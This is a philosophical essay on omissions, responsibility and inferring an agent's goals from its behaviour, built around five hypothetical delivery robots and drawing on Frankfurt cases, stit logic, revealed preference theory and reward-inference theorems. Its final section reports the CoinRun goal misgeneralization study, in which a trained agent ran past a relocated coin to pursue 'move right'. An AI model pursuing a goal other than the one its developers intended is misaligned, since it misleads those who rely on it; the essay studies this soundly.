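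We can avoid the objection by making the norm a condition on failing to act rather than on causing the outcome. Barry's and Carlos's omissions then both made a difference to the plant, but only Barry failed to water it, because only he had promised to. Bernstein takes a similar approach in *Omission Impossible* (2016). She separates omissions from mere absences by how different the world would have to be for the action to occur, and she says that norms don't affect this. A neighbour who could easily have watered the plant therefore causes its death by omission even without a promise, but Abraham Lincoln does not.

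We can also say what difference an omission made without calling it a cause. According to *Omissions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Randolph Clarke takes no position on whether omissions are causes and offers counterfactuals instead, such as that if he had remembered the milk, his wife wouldn't have been disappointed. In *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, Stark (2025) asks for a fuller explanation of why the law should treat omissions as causes instead of as a separate ground for holding people responsible for results. For the robots, it is enough to say that C would have delivered ten parcels if it had gone right, and that its specification called for that.

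### Black, the sharks and the mad scientist

It is less clear that the action must have been available. The corresponding idea for people is that they are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, calls this the principle of alternate possibilities and thinks it is false. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform an action and watches him for signs, such as a twitch, of what he is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against the action, Black would force him to do it, by a threat, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain. But Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt thinks he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, who played no part in what happened.

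One reply is that Jones did have a small alternative, a "flicker of freedom". According to *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, he could have shown the sign that would have made Black step in. This reply doesn't give a deterministic program an alternative. Frankfurt allows us to replace Black with a machine, so we can imagine a device inside C that would change any "right" to "left". With the same code, map and input, C can't produce the "right" that would trigger the device, just as it can't go right. Other philosophers think the story shouldn't persuade anyone. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* says that freedom is compatible with determinism but calls Frankfurt's defense of this view a bad one.

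Black also differs from determinism in that he does nothing, whereas C's code and map made it go left. Frankfurt allows for this by excusing a person only if the sole reason he acted was that he couldn't have done otherwise. Someone who did what he really wanted to do may still be responsible, even if he had no alternative. C and D compared the corridors before going left, so the fact that they had to go left doesn't fully explain why they did, though it explains nearly everything about why E did.

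Frankfurt's 1969 examples concern actions. Fischer argued in *Responsibility and Failure* that omissions are different, and he and Mark Ravizza later gave a well-known example. John sees a child struggling in the sea and believes he could easily save the child, but he can't be bothered and walks on. He doesn't know that sharks would have eaten him if he had gone in. John may be responsible for not trying, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible for not saving the child.

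Similarly, suppose that on Monday a fallen shelf blocked the right corridor and nobody knew. C still went left because of its bad map. An engineer should correct the map, but she can't say that C failed to deliver the ten parcels, because no output would have delivered them.

Frankfurt replied in 1994 by changing what stops John. In his version there are no sharks, but if John had begun to consider a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have driven the thought from his mind. John still can't save the child, but this time he does seem responsible. Clarke gives a similar case in which Sam forgets his promise to babysit, and a mad scientist who would have stopped him from remembering never needs to intervene.

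Alison McIntyre compares two forest rangers who decide not to light a fire that would halt a larger one. The first doesn't know that her fuel tank is empty and her matches are wet, so she isn't responsible for failing to stop the larger fire. The second has what she needs, but a neurologist would have changed her mind if she had seriously considered lighting the fire, and she does seem responsible. McIntyre and Clarke explain the difference by asking what would have happened if the person had decided to act and tried. The second ranger would have lit the fire and Sam would have turned up, but the sharks would have stopped John.

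This suggests that an action is available, in the sense we need, if nothing would stop it from working once attempted. An obstacle between the attempt and the result, such as a shark or a fallen shelf, means that there was no failure to achieve the result. An obstacle that only prevents the attempt doesn't rule out failure. C's code and map are like the mad scientist in this respect, because they prevent C from sending "right" but don't prevent "right" from working once somebody sends it. Replacing the output at the motors gives the same distinction. So we can require that the action was available without agreeing with the sceptic that a deterministic program never fails.

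Philip Swenson doubts that the line matters for responsibility. In *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, he changes the sharks case so that the sharks are in a pen and someone would release them if John went in. If John isn't responsible when the sharks are free, it seems he isn't when they are penned, and then perhaps he isn't in Frankfurt's version, where the obstacle is in his own mind. Swenson thinks Frankfurt's original example fails for the same reason. Cova (2017) replies that Swenson ignores two basic conditions for responsibility, one about what the agent performed and the other about what explains it. Whichever of them is right, the line is useful for robots because it shows whether to repair the corridor or the program.

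### Omitting the impossible

Bernstein's *Omission Impossible* presents a different challenge by arguing that we can omit things nobody could do. Suppose a mathematician tries to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and doesn't. We naturally say she failed to prove it, and that if she hadn't failed, the textbooks would have had to change. We wouldn't say the same of a student with no training who never tried. Bernstein explains this difference by ranking impossible worlds by their similarity to ours. An impossible world in which the mathematician finds the proof resembles ours more than one in which the student does.

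But "failed" also describes an unsuccessful attempt, and it's possible to attempt something impossible. If A drove into the narrow corridor and got stuck, it would have failed to get through, but it hasn't failed to do anything when it stays out. The mathematician's case looks like an unsuccessful attempt, so it doesn't show that leaving an impossible thing undone is a failure to act.

Her theory does apply to C in another sense, because C's program could not have returned "right" on Monday's input. But the same is true of A's program, so we would still need another reason, such as the open corridor, to treat the two robots differently.

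### Seeing to it that

Logicians have a formal way of talking about available actions, called stit logic after the phrase "seeing to it that". In *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (2021), the example is an agent who sees to it that an apartment door is closed. That means the door is closed because of a choice that was available to the agent and that the agent made. Usually several futures are possible at the moment of choice, and each choice keeps some of them and rules out the rest. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) defines the main operators, which we can read as follows for an agent *i* and a sentence φ:

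- □φ: φ is settled, meaning that it is true in all the futures.
- [i]φ, the Chellas operator: φ is true in all the futures that *i*'s choice keeps.
- [i]_d φ, the deliberative operator: [i]φ is true and □φ is false.

Suppose the robot really can go left or right at the fork, and it may or may not rain, so there are four possible futures. If the robot goes right, it sees to it that it is in the right corridor, according to both the Chellas and deliberative operators. It doesn't see to it that it rains, because it could still rain or stay dry after the robot goes right. According to the Chellas operator, the robot also sees to it that 2 + 2 = 4, because that is true in every future, but the deliberative operator excludes this.

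Stit logicians treat refraining as a kind of action, in which the agent sees to it that it does not see to it that φ. With the deliberative operator, we write this as [i]_d ¬[i]_d φ. It is true exactly when *i* doesn't see to it that φ but had another choice by which it would have, so refraining requires that the action was available. This is because "*i* does not see to it that φ" is either true in all the futures a given choice leaves open or false in all of them. If it is true, *i*'s choice guarantees it. The deliberative operator also requires that its truth wasn't already settled, so in some other future *i* does see to it that φ.

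This analysis fails if only one future is possible. Every true sentence is then settled, and *i*'s choice leaves that one future open, so □φ, [i]φ and φ all have the same truth value. The Chellas operator is therefore true of whatever happens, which means that C sees to it even that the sun rises. The deliberative operator requires φ to be both true and false, so it is never true, and on this analysis nobody ever refrains from anything. The best-known book on stit logic, by Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu, is accordingly subtitled *Agents and Choices in Our Indeterminist World*.

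Adding random events doesn't solve the problem. If it may or may not rain but E has only one choice, that choice rules out no possible future, so E still sees to nothing in the deliberative sense.

A model of a deterministic program therefore has to include futures that will not happen, grouped by the program's options. We first list the options, such as sending the signal "left" or "right" to the motors, then work out what would follow from each and treat the results as the futures. The box now means "whichever option the robot takes" instead of "settled". In this model, C and E refrain from delivering ten parcels, but A doesn't, because neither of its options delivers ten. If we took B's options from its own list of moves, B would have only one and would refrain from nothing.

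We also have to decide what counts as a separate agent in the model. In stit logic, any choice by one agent is compatible with any choice by another. If C and the dispatcher's copy of C are two agents, the model must include a future in which C returns "right" and the copy returns "left". We can include that future if we replace their outputs separately. If we instead suppose that their shared algorithm gave a different output, we have to treat them as one agent.

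In ordinary speech, saying that an agent refrained suggests that it knew what it was leaving undone, but C had no information about the ten parcels on the right. The basic operators don't represent knowledge. They also don't represent whether there was a reason to act, so logicians add operators for what an agent ought to do.

### Decisions that never come up

So far the robots have all reached the fork, but a program's policy also covers inputs it never receives. Game theorists have argued about whether a player can be irrational at a point the game never reaches.

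Suppose Ann and Bob take turns, and each can see every earlier move. Ann can stop the game, which gives them 2 points each, or continue. If she continues, Bob can stop with 1 point each or continue. If he continues, Ann can stop with 0 each or continue and end the game with 3 each. Backward induction starts from the last turn. Ann would continue there, because 3 is more than 0. Bob would therefore continue on his turn, and Ann would continue on her first, so they get 3 each.

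Now suppose that Ann stops at once because she knows Bob would stop if he had a turn. Bob also knows that Ann plans to continue on the last turn. His turn never comes, but would stopping have been irrational? Judged by what he actually knows, he would be giving up 2 points. But he would have a turn only if Ann had continued, which would have been a mistake given that he was going to stop. He might then conclude that she plays badly and will stop on the last turn. In that case, stopping to take 1 point would be sensible.

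Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, uses this kind of question to explain two results that seem to contradict each other. A player is substantively rational if, for every point in the game, the player would be rational there if play reached it. Robert Aumann proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on) leads to the backward induction solution, while Robert Stalnaker proved that it does not. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) presents Aumann's result for games without relevant ties, which roughly means that no player has to choose between outcomes they value equally.

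Halpern finds that Aumann and Stalnaker interpret "if play were to reach this point" differently. On Aumann's reading, we judge Bob's unreached decision by what he actually knows about Ann's strategy, so stopping is irrational. On Stalnaker's, Bob may change his mind about Ann after seeing her continue, so stopping can be rational. Halpern gives a single model in which both results are true under suitable assumptions. Others avoid the question by using a weaker standard. The economist Bonanno, for example, uses "material rationality", which concerns only the decisions that play reaches.

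If Bob is a program, we can test what he would do by giving him a record in which Ann continued and seeing whether he stops. We can also read his code to see whether he can revise his estimate of Ann. If he can't, the two readings agree, and stopping is a mistake. If he can, Stalnaker's reading seems better, because Bob would have to choose using the estimate he had when his turn came. Even when stopping would be a mistake, Bob has not failed to continue, because he never had a turn. His policy has a defect, like that of a robot with a wrong direction stored for a corridor it never enters.

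## Failing at one goal or pursuing another

A stored direction can be wrong only relative to a goal. "Left" is a bad entry in a robot's policy if the robot ranks routes by deliveries, but a good one if it ranks them by battery wear. We know how A to E rank routes because we have seen inside them. Someone who only watches the fork has to infer the goal from the same left turns she wants to judge.

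### What a choice reveals

In revealed preference theory, economists infer people's preferences from their choices, assuming that people choose what they like best. If a customer buys apples when pears cost the same, the economist concludes that she likes apples at least as much as pears. But if the shop sold only apples, her purchase is no evidence of how much she likes pears.

The two engineers who disagreed about B's menu will therefore also disagree about its goal. If the menu contains only "left", turning left is consistent with any goal, because B had no other option. If it also contains "right", B either prefers the left corridor or made a mistake. Watching B turn left at the fork on thirty mornings gives the engineers no evidence about which menu to use.

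One might try to spot mistakes by looking for inconsistent choices. Economists often require that if someone picks an option from a large menu, she also picks it from any smaller menu that contains it. Suppose a robot goes left at a two-way fork, but goes right whenever a third corridor is also open. It looks faulty because it breaks this rule by picking "right" from three options but not from two.

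Sensible people also break the rule. A polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will refuse a slice when it is the larger of two, but take it when there is a bigger one on the plate. A diner may order chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frog's legs, because a restaurant that serves frog's legs can probably cook a good steak. The robot may have a similar reason to change its choice if the third corridor opens only after the cleaners have dried the floor on the right.

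Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, calls the idea of judging choices by their consistency alone "essentially confused". He argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, answer him with a version of the theory that judges choices relative to a stated norm. The guest's choices make sense given the norm "never take the largest slice", but an observer has to learn that norm from something other than the choices.

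Another reply is to describe the options more fully. If "taking the largest slice" and "taking the middle slice" are different options, the guest has never reversed a preference. But redescribing options this way can explain away almost any reversal. The observer has to know which differences between menus matter to the chooser, and this again requires knowing something about the chooser's goal.

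In any case, the five robots are perfectly consistent. A search for inconsistency would find nothing wrong with C.

### The circle, and a theorem about it

To say that C failed, an engineer needs to know C's goal. If she infers the goal from C's behaviour, she has to exclude the failed moves, because a failed attempt is a poor guide to its aim. But she can't identify the failures without knowing the goal. At the fork, every one of C's moves is a failure, so excluding them leaves her with no evidence.

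Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state this problem mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which assigns a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation. A planner p takes any reward function and returns a policy π.

A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the environment and the entire policy. An observer of C would then know what it does with every possible map, so she would learn nothing more by watching it.

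Their theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The one-line proof is that there is a planner that returns π whatever the reward function is. So any goal fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, and C might be trying to deliver parcels, to avoid delivering them or to wear out the carpet. Conversely, for any planner that can return π, some reward function makes it do so. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the result as a case of David Hume's principle that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

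People who infer goals from behaviour already knew of two milder ambiguities. First, they can't tell from behaviour whether all the rewards have been doubled or increased by the same amount, but this is harmless because the best action stays the same. Second, different goals may recommend the same action in one place, but an observer can tell them apart by watching an agent that always acts optimally in enough other places. The ambiguity about planners can remain however many places the observer watches, because a mistaken agent may be mistaken in all of them.

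Suppose an assistant has to choose a corridor for C and knows nothing about C's reward function. In the worst case, it picks a corridor worth −1 when the other is worth 1, and loses 2. If it tosses a fair coin instead, its expected loss is 1, and no other rule guarantees a smaller one. More generally, whatever policy an assistant follows, there is a reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

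### Five accounts of one left turn

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three planner and reward pairs that fit any policy. They call these pairs degenerate because each one just restates the policy. The table shows the pairs for a robot that goes left, followed by two other accounts of C. In those two accounts, ten parcels count as a reward of 1 and five as 0.5. The shortfall is the best reward available at the fork minus the reward the robot got.

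| Account | Reward for left | Reward for right | How the planner picks | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser of "go left" | 1 | 0 | Highest reward | 0 |
| Perfect minimiser of the reversed reward | −1 | 0 | Lowest reward | 1 |
| Indifferent, with a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Returns "left" for every reward function | 0 |
| C as we described it | 0.5 | 1 | Highest reward, by a map with no parcels on the right | 0.5 |
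| C with everything reversed | −0.5 | −1 | Lowest reward, by the same map | 0 |

All five accounts predict the same left turn, but they differ in what they imply about how well the robot did. The maximiser of "go left" performs perfectly. The minimiser gets the lowest reward it can every morning. (A footnote by Armstrong and Mindermann gives its regret as −1 per step, but their definition subtracts the actual value from the best one, which makes it 1.) The indifferent robot gets the same reward whatever it does.

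The reversed version of C has the goal of delivering as few parcels as possible, but its planner always picks the action with the lowest reward. On its map, going left earns −0.5 and going right earns 0, so it goes left. In the actual corridors, left is the better choice for that goal. The error in its map cancels out the error in its planner, and it does as well as possible. The same behaviour is therefore a failure on one account of C and a success on the other.

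Running C with different maps doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. C goes right when someone corrects its map, so the goal "go left" no longer fits the whole policy. But an observer can replace that goal with a reward of 1 for whatever C does on each map and 0 for anything else, under which C is again a perfect maximiser.

B is a special case. If "left" is the only move on its list, its planner returns "left" for every reward function, so B has the planner from the third row. It differs from that row only in having parcels as its goal, which doesn't affect what B does.

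### Why the simplest account need not be the right one

A natural response is to prefer the simplest account, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by running the planner on the reward function. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no compatible pair is much shorter than the policy.
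2. Anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair from it with a few short instructions.
3. So the degenerate pairs are almost as short as any compatible pair can be.

For example, suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and the extra instructions never take more than 50. Then every compatible pair takes at least 950 bits, and each degenerate pair takes at most 1,050.

We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Given any planner and reward function, we can reverse the reward function and have the planner reverse it back, which adds only a few bits. The two accounts of C in the table are therefore about equally simple, although in one the robot is trying to deliver parcels and in the other it prefers not to.

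Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that for a human being, the pair we would consider reasonable is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which departures from rationality are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment they cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. A full account of a person would have to give the size of that effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person may answer differently when the questions are reordered. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the point as H(R, p) > H(π), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Someone who knows the policy perfectly is therefore still uncertain about the pair.

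This part is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support partly by noting that nobody has found a simple rule for deriving a reasonable pair from behaviour. It seems less likely to hold for robots. The shortest description of C's policy is probably "find the corridor with the most parcels on the map and go there", which already contains C's goal and most of its planner. The intended pair should then be about as short as the degenerate ones, so simplicity doesn't favour either. For E, the shortest account is the fixed habit, which is also the correct account.

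Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Someone could invent a programming language in which the character "0" stands for the intended pair, but they would already need to know which pair that is. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time, and requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. They find that neither change rules out suitably adjusted degenerate pairs.

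### A goal as a summary of behaviour

Another approach is to deny that there is a hidden goal to discover. Jessica Taylor took this view while defending her proposal that an agent's source code depends on its policy. She considered an agent that works from an idea U of its own goal, where U is higher the more often it turns left. If it imagines turning right on its tenth turn, it has to accept one of three readings:

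- Turning right maximises U after all.
- The agent is maximising something other than U.
- The agent is not a maximiser.

Taylor found it hardest to imagine that turning right maximises U.

An engineer can use the same list for robots that actually depart from the goal she expects. Suppose she expects all five robots to maximise deliveries. Going left serves that goal for A, because the right corridor is too narrow. D is maximising something else, and E isn't a maximiser. But the list has no obvious place for B or C, which have the expected goal and make a mistake. We could say that going left serves C's goal according to C's map, or that it serves B's goal because B has only one option on its menu, but either description would leave the mistake out of the diagnosis.

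This follows from how Taylor understands utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In the formal theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, she says, it is a rationalisation of a coherent policy, meaning that we infer it from what the agent does. If the agent's policy doesn't maximise U, then U isn't its utility function, so on this view nothing can be bad at pursuing its own goal.

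Rationalisations are also very easy to find for deterministic programs. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider a program connected to an environment that sometimes produces a success signal. The program is optimal for that environment if no other policy has a higher chance of producing at least one success. They show that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the only optimal policy for some environment.

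To prove this for C, we imagine a depot where any departure from C's policy rules out success forever. C's policy is the only optimal one there, so we can describe C as a perfectly rational robot that believes it is in that depot. This proof doesn't work for a robot that tosses a coin at the fork, because its policy is a mixture of deterministic policies. If the mixture is optimal, each of those policies is optimal too, so the mixture is never the only optimal policy.

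This result goes further in one way than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which relies on choosing a strange planner. Here the planner is perfect, and the observer chooses the agent's beliefs as well as its goal. McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by special features of their behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper with the proofs, questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

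However, McGregor and colleagues doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behavior by a belief that any other action would ruin everything. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't determine which of the permissible descriptions is better. They suspect that the answer may involve bounded rationality, where we compare an agent only with others that have the same limits. B is optimal for delivering parcels among programs that can output only "left", but not among programs that can output either move. This is the same problem we had with B's menu, except that the menu now consists of programs.

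Limits can also change what counts as a good policy. Suppose a robot with no memory meets two forks that look the same, and reaches its destination only by going straight at the first and left at the second. Any deterministic policy makes the same choice at both forks and always fails, but a robot that flips a fair coin at each fork succeeds a quarter of the time. McGregor and colleagues use a puzzle of this kind, the absent-minded driver, to show that a random policy can be the only optimal one when memory is limited.

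### A goal as something inside the agent

On the rival view, a goal is an internal state that the agent's behaviour may fail to serve. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. If a goal is whatever the behaviour maximises, this person's goal includes smoking. Evans and colleagues point out that a model might predict the smoking accurately without identifying what the person values.

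Taylor's position allows something similar. She distinguishes an agent's working idea of its utility function from the function that its policy maximises, and calls it an error to confuse them. In C, the working idea is the setting that makes the planner rank routes by parcels. C's policy doesn't maximise deliveries, and an engineer who says that C failed is referring to this gap. If "goal" means the working idea, then B and C fail at their goals and D doesn't.

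For these robots, the internal view is more useful. An engineer can use it to work out that she should correct C's map and change D's setting, while under the other view both robots have the same description, "maximises left turns". But the internal view applies only if a program has an internal state that works as a goal, and some programs don't have an obvious one. A program that looks up its tic-tac-toe moves in a table may play perfectly even though no entry in the table represents winning.

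### Assuming which mistakes are likely

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation or a preference for simplicity. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are likely. An observer who makes such assumptions can start with the planner and use it to infer goals. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* supposes that anyone who knows both the planner and the policy can deduce the reward function. This isn't true of B, because its planner returns "left" for every reward function, but with most planners the policy rules out at least some goals.

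The usual assumption is that people do what is best for them, apart from random slips. This is reasonable for Austin's missed putt, but it fails for C, which makes the same mistake every morning. Anyone who assumes slips are random will take a repeated mistake as strong evidence of a preference.

Evans and colleagues therefore modelled two systematic errors, false beliefs and inconsistency over time. In the simplest version of the second, they divided the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *d*. A person who discounts like this takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only 110/2 = 55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110/32 is about 3.4 and 100/31 is about 3.2. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

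They applied this to simulated people walking to a restaurant. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and she ends up in the doughnut shop. Her route was poor for either destination, but it makes sense if she preferred the café and didn't foresee the temptation. Beth does foresee it and takes a longer route to the café. In another example, an agent chose doughnuts on two occasions out of three, and the model still gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without the inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts.

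Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain routes like Alice's and Beth's. The participants, who had already seen evidence that the walkers liked the café, gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. These ratings support the model as an account of how people judge one another, but they don't show that the judgments are correct.

False beliefs are more relevant to C, and they leave more room for doubt. If a noodle shop on Beth's long route is closed, she may have gone that way because she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed. In the model, this explanation is more plausible the more likely she was to believe that the shop was open. Similarly, C's left turns fit both a robot that ranks routes by parcels and has a bad map and a robot that ranks routes by battery wear and has a good map. An observer chooses between these explanations based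 on her prior opinion about maps. If she bases her list of likely errors on human psychology, she may also leave out errors that machines make, such as B's missing move.

More data and faster computers wouldn't remove the need for such assumptions. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano discusses a plan to build helpful systems that infer users' preferences from what they say and do, then act on those preferences. The "easy" version grants the observer unlimited computing power and data about behaviour. The system must still find a better policy than the one it is learning from. With complete data on C, it could copy C perfectly, but it would then go left forever. To improve on C, it has to know which of C's moves were mistakes.

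*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes weaker assumptions. It studies an observer who watches a learner that acts badly at first and improves. It assumes either that the learner's average shortfall disappears over time or that the learner settles into a pattern of choosing better actions more often. In these settings, it proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward function, or proves that no guarantee is possible. A learner's later choices can show what it was trying to do when it made its earlier mistakes. But C never improves. An observer who mistook it for such a learner would expect it to find the ten parcels eventually and, when it didn't, would conclude that it wasn't trying to deliver them.

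*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) extends revealed preference theory to agents that use resources to gather information before they act. It lists inequalities that an agent's choices across several environments satisfy exactly when the agent could be maximising its utility, with that resource use taken into account. This makes some ignorance reasonable, since a robot might leave a corridor unchecked because checking would use too much battery. But the inequalities are usually consistent with a set of possible goals and resource requirements. They also rest on the assumption that the agent is a maximiser, so they can't by themselves show that it made a mistake.

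### Whether a goal helps us predict

Dennett, who wrote about Austin's putt, also has an account of goals. We take what he calls the physical stance when we predict a system from its physical makeup. We take the intentional stance when we treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and work out what such an agent would do. A system has goals, in the sense that interests Dennett, if the intentional stance is a good way of predicting it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises his view as roughly that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is goal-directed.

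*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws already explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which we couldn't explain just by saying that the stone wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. One of the neural networks in the go program AlphaGo can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a good deal.

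They turned this comparison into a calculation. In one set of hypotheses, the system is a device that responds to what is in front of it and to its own last move. In the other, it is an agent that heads for one of four coloured balloons and takes wrong steps at an unknown rate. Each set starts with a probability of one half, which is updated by Bayes' rule according to how well the set predicted the system's path around a small grid.

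| Behaviour on the grid | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device, by more than 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent, by nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device, with a probability of 0.92 |

The system took almost twice as many steps as it needed to reach the blue balloon, but the calculation still classified it as an agent making mistakes. A poor route to a distant balloon can be good evidence of a goal, because few other hypotheses predict that the system would get there at all. In another test, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the agent hypotheses allowed for a change of goal, they predicted this path far better than the device hypotheses did. Without that allowance, they predicted it worse.

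The fork provides much less evidence. We apply the formulas of Orseau and colleagues to thirty mornings at the fork, treating it as one situation with two moves and allowing two goals, parcels and battery. We assume that the agent's map is correct, as in their grid tests. Thirty left turns then have a probability of 1/31 under the device hypotheses, under the battery goal, and even under the parcel goal, where the unknown error rate could be close to 100 per cent. The resulting probability is 1/2 for a device and 1/4 for each goal, and it would be the same after three hundred mornings.

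An agent that takes the wrong one of two corridors every time is a perfect minimiser, so this tie is an instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem with reversed rewards. We can break the tie by assuming that an agent errs less than half the time. The battery goal then becomes about two billion times as probable as the parcel goal, which is right for D but wrong for C, although both robots produced the same data. Including false maps among the hypotheses would make C's true goal more probable, but how much more would depend on how common we assumed false maps to be.

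*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only on small grids. McGregor and colleagues say such an approach must overcome the challenge of their theorem, since every deterministic device is a perfect agent for some goal and some beliefs. Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem on the grid by allowing only four goals. If they had included "run in circles", the first verdict in the table might have been different.

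### Looking inside

C and D differ inside, so an engineer could read their code instead of watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how this helps. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if he has two particular cards. Bob is playing very confidently, as if he had them. Alice bets that her hand is better, which ends the round. She may want to win the money, and expect to win because the two cards are unlikely. Or she may have the exact opposite goal in this hand, to lose to Bob in order to flatter him, and expect to lose because of his confidence.

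They write out a program for each version of Alice. The first uses the cards to estimate her chance of winning and bets if it is above one half. The second uses Bob's behaviour to estimate it and bets if it is below one half. Both programs bet, but anyone who reads them can tell which one is trying to win money. In the same way, an engineer can see from C's planner that it compares parcels, and from D's that it compares battery wear.

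*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a formal test along these lines. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the situation. Given a system and one such problem, the test checks whether the system's internal states behave like beliefs about the hidden part and whether the system acts optimally given those beliefs. C would pass if the goal is to collect parcels and their location is hidden, since going left is optimal for a robot that believes the right corridor is empty. B would pass only if the problem includes only one available move, because its map correctly shows ten parcels on the right. The result therefore depends on someone specifying which moves are available, even though the test examines the robot's internal states.

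A system can pass the test for more than one problem, so passing doesn't single out a goal. It can also be unclear what the parts of a program refer to. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading Alice's code works only if a variable with a name like "chance of winning" tracks her chance of winning. The name has no effect on what the program does. An engineer who finds a setting labelled "parcels" in C still has to check that the numbers it ranks are counts of parcels, since someone may have reused the label for something else.

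## Tests that tell inability, error and a different goal apart

An engineer who doesn't trust the label "parcels" can change the parcel counts on the map and see whether the robot changes its route. She can check other explanations in the same way. The table shows where each robot goes after each of four changes, made one at a time. If a change affects the building, she also records it on the robot's map.

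| Robot | Widen the right corridor | Add "right" to the list of moves | Correct the map | Make the left route the more wearing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **Right** | Left | Left | Left |
| B | Left | **Right** | Left | Left |
| C | Left | Left | **Right** | Left |
| D | Left | Left | Left | **Right** |
| E | Left | Left | Left | Left |

A needs the new entry on its map as well as the wider corridor. Without the entry, A would keep going left because its map would be false, like C's.

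Correcting C's map changes data that the program reads, while adding a move to B's list changes the program itself. This distinction is partly conventional, like the one between C and its circumstances. The programmer could have stored B's list in a file next to the map, and the engineer would learn the same thing about B either way.

A robot with both B's short list and C's false map would go left in all four tests, just like E. It would go right only if the engineer fixed both, so she may have to combine changes before concluding that a robot has no planner. She also has to assume that the planner is roughly sensible, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to these responses too.

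### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran a test of this kind on an agent that had learned to play the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, it received a reward only for getting the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

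The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles on the way, so it had kept its skill. Langosco and colleagues classed runs in which an agent died or got stuck as failures of capability and counted them separately. They call the other kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which an agent acts capably in new circumstances but appears to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

They also tested what that goal might be. In ordinary levels, an agent with the goal "move right" would behave the same as one with the goal "move to the wall". So they made a wall that the agent could pass through, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. This supports "move right". But the agent's critic, the component that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted that the agent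 would stop there.

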